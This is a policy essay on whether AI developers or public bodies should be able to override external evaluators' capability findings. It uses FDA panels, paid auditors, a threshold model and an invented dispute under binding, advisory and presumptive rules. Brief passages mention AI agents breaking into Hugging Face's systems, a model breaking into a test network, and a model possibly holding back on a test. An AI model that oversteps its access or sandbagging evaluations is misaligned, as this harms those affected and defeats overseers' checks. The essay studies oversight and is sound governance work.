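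### Interests, duties and courts

An FDA official who approves a drug against a panel's advice earns nothing from its sales. Many of a developer's executives and staff own shares in the company, so they gain from a release and lose from a pause. The company may also permanently lose customers who switch to rivals during a pause. OpenAI expects the use of AI to build better AI to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". The FDA has no competitor in approving drugs for the American market, so it can make a company wait without losing business to another regulator.

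The FDA also owes the public some account of its work. It must record the reasons for its decisions and publish transcripts of its panels' meetings. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) points out, however, that the agency does not routinely explain why it chose the questions it asks its panels. A developer's directors, by contrast, owe their duties mainly to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public interest along with profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

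Courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, as they did with some of the EPA's air-quality standards. This check works better against refusals than approvals, because a company that is refused approval can easily show a loss, while a future patient may struggle to do so. Courts have no general power to review whether a private AI developer had a good reason for rejecting its evaluator's finding. The question is likely to reach a court only after someone has been hurt, unless a statute or contract provides for earlier review.

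### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FDA and AI developers both choose their own outside experts, but most FDA panel members have careers elsewhere and do not need the agency's business. An evaluator may depend on the developer for fees, and nearly always depends on it for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that dependence on access can discourage unwelcome findings even when the developer pays the evaluator nothing. Researchers who test models without permission may lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

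Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could try another. This gave agencies an incentive to give high ratings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see the same incentive in AI evaluation, where developers choose and pay for much of the work.

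The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories over two years. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Some auditors had probably taken no measurements, since an audit could cost as little as $200, less than the measurements themselves.

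The researchers assigned half the factories to a reformed system, in which each factory had to use an auditor picked at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

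Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. These rules had not been enough while the factory still chose and paid the auditor. This is a reason to doubt that disclosure rules and cooling-off periods alone would make AI evaluators independent.

The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed, and they cautioned against assuming the same result in other industries. Engineers could also return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second evaluator could repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, but would have more trouble checking a judgment that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research.

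The factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest sites. The researchers think factory owners expected more reliable reports to reach the regulator, which could fine factories or close them. If the factories themselves had decided what to do about a bad reading, honest auditors might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would likewise make their warnings more trustworthy but leave the developer free to override them.

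Frontier developers should be able to afford such a fund. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and continuous auditing would cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies of this size. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have a separate administrator collect compulsory fees, choose the evaluators and pay them.

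### The developer's private knowledge

A drug company usually knows more about its product than either the FDA or the panel does. The FDA sees more of the application than its panel, and it had spent a year working through the aducanumab data with Biogen. But when the FDA overrides its panel, it is still judging another organization's product, whereas an AI developer overriding its evaluator would be judging its own.

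Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this never becomes public. Regulators may not even know that a model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a company could use a highly capable system internally for years without detection, unless an employee spoke out or the company eventually released it. California now requires large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. This gives regulators more information, but they still rely on the developer's own account.

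Outsiders admitted by a developer still see only part of the evidence. In the summer of 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Brundage and colleagues think that even an audit lasting several months, with much better access than is usual today, could miss an undisclosed training run.

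This gap gives developers a real argument for keeping the final decision. The evaluator may have tested an old version of the model, or the model may have seemed to break into a test network only because someone left the password in a file. The developer's engineers would notice such mistakes sooner than anyone else.

A developer with evidence that the evaluator's finding is wrong can show it to the evaluator, under confidentiality if necessary. If the developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as auditors of company accounts can. The developer's superior knowledge therefore supports a right to reply and to have the finding reconsidered, but not a right to release the model based on evidence that nobody else has seen.

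The developer may also know less than it could. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 1983 economic analysis by Steven Shavell, which found that people engaged in a risky activity tend to know more about its dangers than a regulator does, but may invest too little in understanding or reducing them. A company that does not expect to pay for most of the harm has less reason to look for it.

### A model of the two mistakes

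Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, given all the evidence. Let H be the harm from proceeding if the model has crossed the threshold, and D the harm from pausing if it has not. The expected harm is pH from proceeding and (1 − p)D from pausing. Overriding the finding is right for society only when pH is smaller, which means p is below D/(D + H).

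Medical researchers have proposed the same formula as a rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although it is not widely used in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment, and the harm is what a healthy patient suffers from it. In the AI case, the disease corresponds to a crossed threshold and the treatment to a pause.

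If H is 100 and D is 5, society's cut-off is 5/105, or about 5%. A decision-maker who bears only a share h of the harm and a share d of the loss from pausing will override when p is below dD/(dD + hH). The table shows how the cut-off changes with h and d.

| Decision-maker | h | d | Overrides when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Developer | 0.02 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Developer with ten times the liability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13% |
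| Developer whose rivals must also pause | 0.02 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Agency | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Agency under strong pressure to approve | 0.1 | 0.8 | 29% |

All these numbers are illustrative. The developer's 0.02 assumes that lawsuits and lost reputation would cost it a small fraction of the damage from a catastrophe, because victims may struggle to prove the cause and the company can lose no more than it owns. Its 0.6 assumes that most of the cost of a pause is its own lost revenue and idle hardware, and that waiting customers bear the rest. The agency's 0.5 is the weight its officials give to the harm, out of duty or fear of blame, and not a share of the damage that the agency would pay for. Its 0.2 assumes that officials notice only some of what people lose by waiting.

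Only the ratio of the two shares matters. A decision-maker who bore 1% of the harm and 1% of the loss from pausing would choose exactly as society would. The developer's cut-off is too high because its share of the loss from pausing is 30 times its share of the harm, and it would be too high at any ratio above one. The ratio could be higher than the table assumes, because revenue that moves to a rival during a pause is a loss to the developer but not to society, so d could even exceed one.

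A developer of this kind could override its evaluator without doubting the evaluator's competence. Suppose one model in ten crosses the threshold, and the evaluator catches 80% of those that do while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The probability that a model crosses the threshold is then about 47% after a warning and about 2.4% after a clearance. Society should pause after a warning and proceed after a clearance. The developer in the table would proceed both times, and the agency would pause both times, so the evaluator's ruling would not change either one's decision.

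Under these assumptions, though, the agency's worst mistake would do about a twentieth as much harm as the developer's. The agency's would be excessive caution, pausing when the chance of a crossing was just over 2%, which would do society about 3 units more harm than proceeding. The developer's would be excessive boldness, proceeding when the chance was just under 60%, which would do about 58 units more harm than pausing.

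The classic formula applies when no further test is available, but a developer and its evaluator can often run one. The formula also treats probability and harm as separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that defining a disease by its outcomes counts those outcomes twice, and a capability threshold defined by expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, would have the same problem. Most importantly, the formula assumes that everyone estimates p honestly, but people who want to release a product may persuade themselves that p is low.

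### Why one cut-off does not suit every case

Research on drug approval shows that the right cut-off depends heavily on what is at stake. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a trial of a useless drug will appear to show that it works. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimise total harm to patients from wrong approvals and wrong refusals. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the result was 27.9%, so the usual standard was much too strict. It was somewhat too loose for prostate cancer, where the result was 1.2%.

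These figures are error rates for a trial, not the probability that a particular drug fails, so they can't be compared with the cut-offs in the table. D and H will vary for AI too. Delaying a model that is about to speed up the search for a cancer drug is worse than delaying a slightly better chatbot. Someone who counts both D and H in full should therefore have discretion to proceed in unusual cases.

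Montazerhodjat and Lo also infer from an approval standard how its users must weigh the two errors. Anyone could do the same with an AI override. Suppose a developer accepts that there is a 30% chance its model has crossed the threshold and releases it anyway. If that decision is right for society, a needless pause must be at least 43% as bad as releasing a model that has crossed the threshold. The developer might find that figure difficult to defend in public.

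### Agencies with interests of their own

Drug companies have helped fund the FDA's reviews through fees since 1992, which might encourage the agency to treat them as customers. But the application fee is due whatever the agency decides, and a company that dislikes the decision cannot take its application to another American regulator, whereas an AI developer can usually hire another evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues regard the FDA's arrangement as a useful precedent because the companies pay for the work while a public agency makes the decision.

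Politics is a more serious problem. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 without convening a panel and without reliable evidence that the drug saved lives or reduced illness. Daval and Kesselheim write that many people thought pressure from the Trump administration had driven the decision, which the agency later reversed. An official who expects to be fired for refusing a drug bears a large share of the loss from delay. In the table, that pressure raises the agency's cut-off from 2% to 29%, higher than that of a developer facing much greater liability.

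A public body is subject to outside checks that can expose a bad override and sometimes reverse it, though it is not automatically a safer decision-maker than a company. Congressional investigators obtained the FDA's internal minutes on aducanumab, and Medicare decided separately whether to pay for the drug. The minutes of a developer's release meeting may stay private unless they come out in a lawsuit or an employee discloses them.

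### Developers with reasons for caution

Liability can make a company careful. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that a drug company whose shareholders would pay for wrongful-death suits may worry more about side effects than patients dying of pancreatic cancer do. Liability works best when victims can identify the product that hurt them and the company has enough money to compensate them. After an AI-assisted epidemic, victims might not be able to identify the product, and the developer might not have enough money.

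A developer that fears for its reputation may hold back a model that could embarrass it, or it may avoid finding out that there is a problem. Charnock and colleagues report that developers may worry about on-site evaluators uncovering improprieties, and may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a good result. Brundage and colleagues add that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could lead developers to hide information and evaluators to soften their conclusions.

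Competition gives developers a more respectable argument. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by one company prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents a fifth, the harm at stake falls from 100 to 20, and society's own cut-off rises from about 5% to 20%. This reasoning is sound if the facts are right, but every developer can use it, and all of them may then release models that each would have preferred to hold back. A developer also has an interest in believing that its rivals are close behind. A government can check whether the rivals are close and, with the right powers, make them pause too.

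### Evaluators who gain from their findings

Developers can fairly reply that evaluators are not neutral either. A lenient evaluator may win repeat business, while a nonprofit that exists to warn about AI can gain attention and perhaps donations from an alarming report. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and share ideas about which risks matter, and that this could produce a "monoculture". They want evaluators to treat bias as a predictable problem, as forensic laboratories do, and to keep a record that links each conclusion to its evidence.

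A finding should get more weight when it goes against the evaluator's likely bias. If the developer chose and paid the evaluator, a warning is fairly convincing because the evaluator had a reason not to give it, while a clearance is less convincing. The opposite holds for an organisation that raises money by warning of danger. If an evaluator flagged every model, its warnings would provide no information.

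In the model, missing a threshold crossing is 20 times as bad as pausing needlessly, so society should tolerate quite a few false alarms. When there is good reason to suspect a false alarm, another evaluator can look at the evidence. Even if the first evaluator is biased, the developer is not a suitable judge, because it usually has a larger stake in the answer.

### Overrides that suit a public body

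A public body can properly accept a finding that a model is dangerous and still allow its release because the benefits justify the danger. For example, it might let hospitals use a model with dangerous hacking skills to find and fix flaws in their own networks. In doing so, it decides whose safety to put at risk and for what purpose, and the people affected can at least vote for the government that makes that decision. A developer should not have this power over a serious risk to outsiders, because it would be weighing its own revenue against other people's losses.

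The same is true of overrides based on competition or national security. A developer can present evidence about its rivals, but it cannot see their unreleased models and has no authority to stop them.

In a dispute over the evidence, the developer should be able to correct factual errors, submit new results and ask for a second opinion from an evaluator it did not choose. A public body could then settle the dispute and publish its reasons, which a court could review. The public body should also control changes to the threshold. A developer might have good reasons to revise its threshold for future models, but it should not be able to change the threshold for a model already under review.

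Overriding a clearance is the one power that suits a developer better than an agency, because a developer that holds back a model its evaluator has cleared bears much of the loss itself.

American developers currently make these decisions themselves, but a company could reduce its conflict of interest before Congress acts by giving the power to override to people with less to gain. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a partial precedent. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the board members' contracts are with a trust rather than with Meta, and no one can end a contract without the consent of separate trustees. An AI developer could give a similar body, whose members owned none of its shares, the final say on releasing a model after a warning. Meta's board still relies on the company to top up the trust, so the AI developer would also need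 to provide funding that it could not withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

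## Binding, advisory and presumptive rules compared on one case

Even if an independent body had the final say on a release, it would still matter what the developer could do with the model before the ruling and how strong a reason the body needed to reject the evaluator's finding. An invented dispute shows how much depends on these details.

Suppose a model crosses a developer's threshold for automating AI research if it can complete at least half of a set of research projects that would each take one of the developer's researchers two weeks. An evaluator gives an unreleased model 40 such projects, and it completes 23 of them, or 57.5%. On day 0 the evaluator reports that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer had planned to release the model on day 10 and start using it that day to help build its successor.

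The developer's engineers then notice that eight of the 40 projects closely resemble code in the model's training data. The model completed all eight, perhaps by remembering the solutions. Without them it completed 15 of 32, or 47%, which is under the threshold. But both samples are small. If the projects fairly represent the company's research, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 42% to 71% on the full set and 31% to 64% without the disputed eight. The objection is therefore reasonable but doesn't show that the model is under the threshold. Real disputes can be this close, as when Brinsa reported an indicator of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2.

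The pause has to cover using the model to build more capable models, as well as its release, because most of the danger here is that the model can speed up AI research inside the company. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait on new frontier models works this way, and Parekh notes that it still lets staff use the model for safety and security work.

### If the finding is binding

The pause starts on day 0. On day 5 the developer sends the evaluator its evidence about the eight projects. The evaluator may correct its mistake, but nobody can force it to. If it declines, the model stays on hold until the evaluator's next scheduled review, say on day 90.

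This rule takes the decision away from the company that profits from the release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for a similar rule, under which a model must pass a review before public release. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a broader version. Whenever a model failed a set of evaluations, its developer would pause certain research and development. Other developers would be told of the dangerous capability and pause related work, and all of them would resume only if they reached certain safety thresholds. A developer that paused would then lose less ground to its rivals, though an agreement between rivals to pause could raise antitrust problems unless a government organised it.

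The main objection is that tests go wrong. External evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). There is also no agreed way to measure AI's progress in improving itself, according to Khan's markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. If the eight projects did mislead the evaluator, the developer would release its model 80 days late for nothing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei described a delay of just six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

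Supporters can reply that better access would prevent many of these errors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. A needless pause probably does much less harm than ignoring a correct warning. These are good arguments for a strict rule, but they do not justify refusing to reconsider eight identifiable projects. Sexton, too, wants decisions to be time-bound and as reversible as possible.

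A binding rule could also make evaluators timid. If finding that a model crossed the threshold would halt a company's main product, an evaluator with a borderline result may prefer to call it inconclusive.

### If the finding is advisory

Suppose the developer may go ahead as long as it publishes a reply. It doesn't have to change anything on day 0. On day 5 the engineers tell the chief executive about the eight projects, and on day 8 the chief executive decides that the test was unreliable. On day 10 the developer releases the model, starts using it to build the successor, and publishes a one-paragraph reply about contaminated test questions. The evaluator writes 20 new projects that cannot have been in the training data, and on day 21 it reports that the model completed 14 of them. The warning now looks right, but the model has already been working on its successor for 11 days.

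An advantage of advisory findings is that the developer makes the decision itself and cannot later blame the evaluator for it. The developer also knows the model best, and in this example its own engineers found the flaw in the test. An evaluator may report a worrying result more freely if the report will not automatically stop anything. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as work that can "complement and support" the developer's own, and OpenAI's blueprint would likewise leave release decisions with developers.

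But advice may not stop a company from going ahead. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside AI companies, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

Bad publicity and lawsuits, which defenders of advisory findings usually say will keep developers careful, could plausibly do so for a product whose faults show up in customers' hands. They are much less likely to work for a model that speeds up research inside the company, because customers cannot see what it does and there may be no identifiable victim until much later.

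### If the finding is presumptive

Under a presumptive rule the pause also starts on day 0. On day 5 the developer files its objection with a public body and publishes a summary. On day 7 the public body returns the finding to the evaluator and asks whether the result holds without the eight disputed projects. The evaluator runs its 20 new projects and answers on day 21, and the public body has until day 28 to decide.

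If the model completes only six of the new projects, its total excluding the disputed projects is 21 of 52, or 40%, and the public body lifts the pause. If it completes 14, the total is 29 of 52, or 56%, and the finding stands. Some doubt would remain at 56%, but under a presumptive rule that doubt counts against the developer.

The table compares the three rules, assuming that the new test gives the right answer.

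| Rule | If the model had crossed the threshold | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Stays on hold | Released 80 days late, unless the evaluator corrects itself |
| Advisory | In use from day 10 | Released on time |
| Presumptive | Stays on hold | Released up to 18 days late |

The new test could also give the wrong answer, and it gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass. If the model's true success rate is 55%, then after 15 successes in the first 32 projects, it would have about a 41% chance of finishing below half overall after 20 more. The public body could require a combined rate of 45% or less before lifting the pause, which would reduce the chance of wrongly lifting it to about 13%. But a model with the same first results and a true success rate of 40% would then have about a 40% chance of staying on hold, up from 13%. A larger test would reduce both errors but would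 probably take longer.

A more common worry is that presumptions weaken over time. Once one developer has escaped a pause by pointing to contaminated questions, every developer may claim to have found some, and an overworked public body may start sending findings back automatically. Listed British companies often repeated the same explanation for years when they did not comply with their governance code. But excuses become routine when they have no consequences, and a developer that stays paused while it argues has some reason to argue only when it expects to win.

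### Building the presumptive rule

That reply works only if the pause stays in force during the dispute. The makers of Translarna could sell it while European officials reconsidered a negative opinion, so they gained from every extra month. If the pause stays in force, a developer with a valid objection loses up to 18 days, and its customers wait too. A developer could abuse the exception for safety work by relabelling ordinary research as safety research, so the public body would need to see logs of how staff used the model. An evaluator could also abuse the pause by issuing a warning on weak evidence, so the rule should require a minimum number of test projects and a stated margin of error before a finding takes effect.

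*The developer has to publish its reasons before it acts.* The chair of the aducanumab panel received the FDA's reasons on the day of the approval, when no reply could change it. Some material should stay private, because releasing the test projects would spoil them for future use, and details of a company's methods could help its rivals. In this example the developer could publish the number of disputed projects and the kind of overlap it found, and give the rest to the public body. A developer could abuse this by redacting everything that matters, since it can plausibly call almost anything confidential. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic. The public body should therefore disregard any argument the developer redacts without good reason.

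The aducanumab approval also rested on a question the panel had never considered, which suggests a further requirement that *no ground counts unless the evaluator was asked about it*. Suppose that on day 20 the developer stops arguing about the eight projects and says its monitoring would catch the model before it did harm. That may be true, but the evaluator has not tested the monitoring, so the claim cannot lift the pause yet. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which would encourage the developer to state its monitoring claim at the start.

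The drawback is that a sound argument raised late has to wait for testing. Developers could also protect themselves by listing 30 grounds on day 5, which would overload the evaluator. The public body could prevent this by accepting only a few grounds, each of which would change the result if correct.

*The public body may return the finding once, with a time limit.* The EU's new medicines law does not limit how often the Commission may send an opinion back. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over an auditor's conclusions, and allowing one return roughly achieves that. Fourteen days is short for writing 20 good research projects, but industry would probably resist a much longer period. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao reports that IBM's chief executive,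 Arvind Krishna, wants government reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Carvao would have Congress set the timetable.

Allowing only one return means a mistake in the new test may go uncorrected. The clock should stop while the evaluator waits for access. If the developer changes the model in the meantime, it should apply for a new evaluation instead of asking for another return.

*Someone other than the developer decides.* The official who approved eteplirsen had no shares in the company, but she still resolved a scientific dispute in her own favour. A public body has no product to sell, but it needs staff who can follow an argument about contaminated tests. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

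Political abuse is harder to prevent than understaffing. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The libertarian Cato Institute reports that Anthropic shut the model down because the ban was so complicated to enforce, and complains that the industry had no clear public standard for what makes a model dangerous. Sexton writes that no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models, and that the administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

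The officials may have had a real security concern, but nobody outside could check. In the invented case, the public body would have the narrower job of deciding whether the evaluator's finding contains a specified error. It would publish its reasons whether it lifted the pause or kept it, and a court could review them quickly.

The last requirement, which OpenAI's blueprint lacks, is that *a missed deadline does not mean permission*. If the public body has not decided by day 28, the pause should continue. The developer of a harmless model may then have to wait because an office is short of staff. An official who wanted to block a company could also avoid defending a decision by never making one, much as a health panel that does not meet issues no ratings for anyone to challenge. The developer should therefore be able to ask a court to order a decision within, say, a week.

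If the evaluator has not answered by day 21, the public body should instead decide on the evidence it has. Otherwise an evaluator could protect a weak finding by ignoring questions about it.

### Mixed rules

A rule could make warnings binding and clearances advisory, so that a developer must withhold a model that fails but does not have to release one that passes. Clearances deserve less weight because tests miss things. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it "extremely likely" that current evaluations will overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If the model in the example had completed only 15 of the 40 projects, a public body that suspected it of holding back should still have been able to order another test. Anthropic's optional limits on the agency's discretion do not provide for such a retest.

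This mix puts a lot of pressure on the evaluator, because only a warning immediately burdens the developer. It would work badly if the developer also chose and paid the evaluator. Like any binding rule, it is also vulnerable to test errors, so a presumption is better for warnings, at least until the dispute ends.

Another mix would make the finding binding but leave the response open. Once the public body had confirmed the finding on day 28, the developer could no longer deny that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could propose ways to use the model safely. It might let the model fix bugs but not design training experiments, or require a person to approve each large training run. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, a sensible response would be Sexton's idea of giving first access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

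Amodei's November outline is close to this. As Parekh summarises it, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. A developer with strong enough safeguards could therefore continue after crossing a threshold.

If the law leaves the response open, the developer can easily end up doing nothing. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not require it to stop development when it crosses its threshold for automated research. The law should therefore set a default, such as the pause in the example, that stays in force until the public body accepts something else. Combined with a presumption during the 28 days, this is probably the best arrangement for a threshold that nobody can yet measure precisely. It lets the developer correct a bad test without letting it decide alone that its safeguards are good enough.

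If a finding's force also depended on its quality, a developer could weaken an unwelcome warning in advance, because it controls much of the evaluator's access. Under a law that made findings with Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance grades binding and treated the rest as advice, the developer could keep a warning advisory by restricting what the evaluator sees.

A developer could exploit a rule on outdated findings in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. This makes sense for a clearance, since a developer should not rely on a test done before the model got new tools. But if warnings lapsed as easily, the developer in the example could retrain its model slightly on day 1 and declare the warning obsolete. A warning should lapse only after the changed model has passed a new test.
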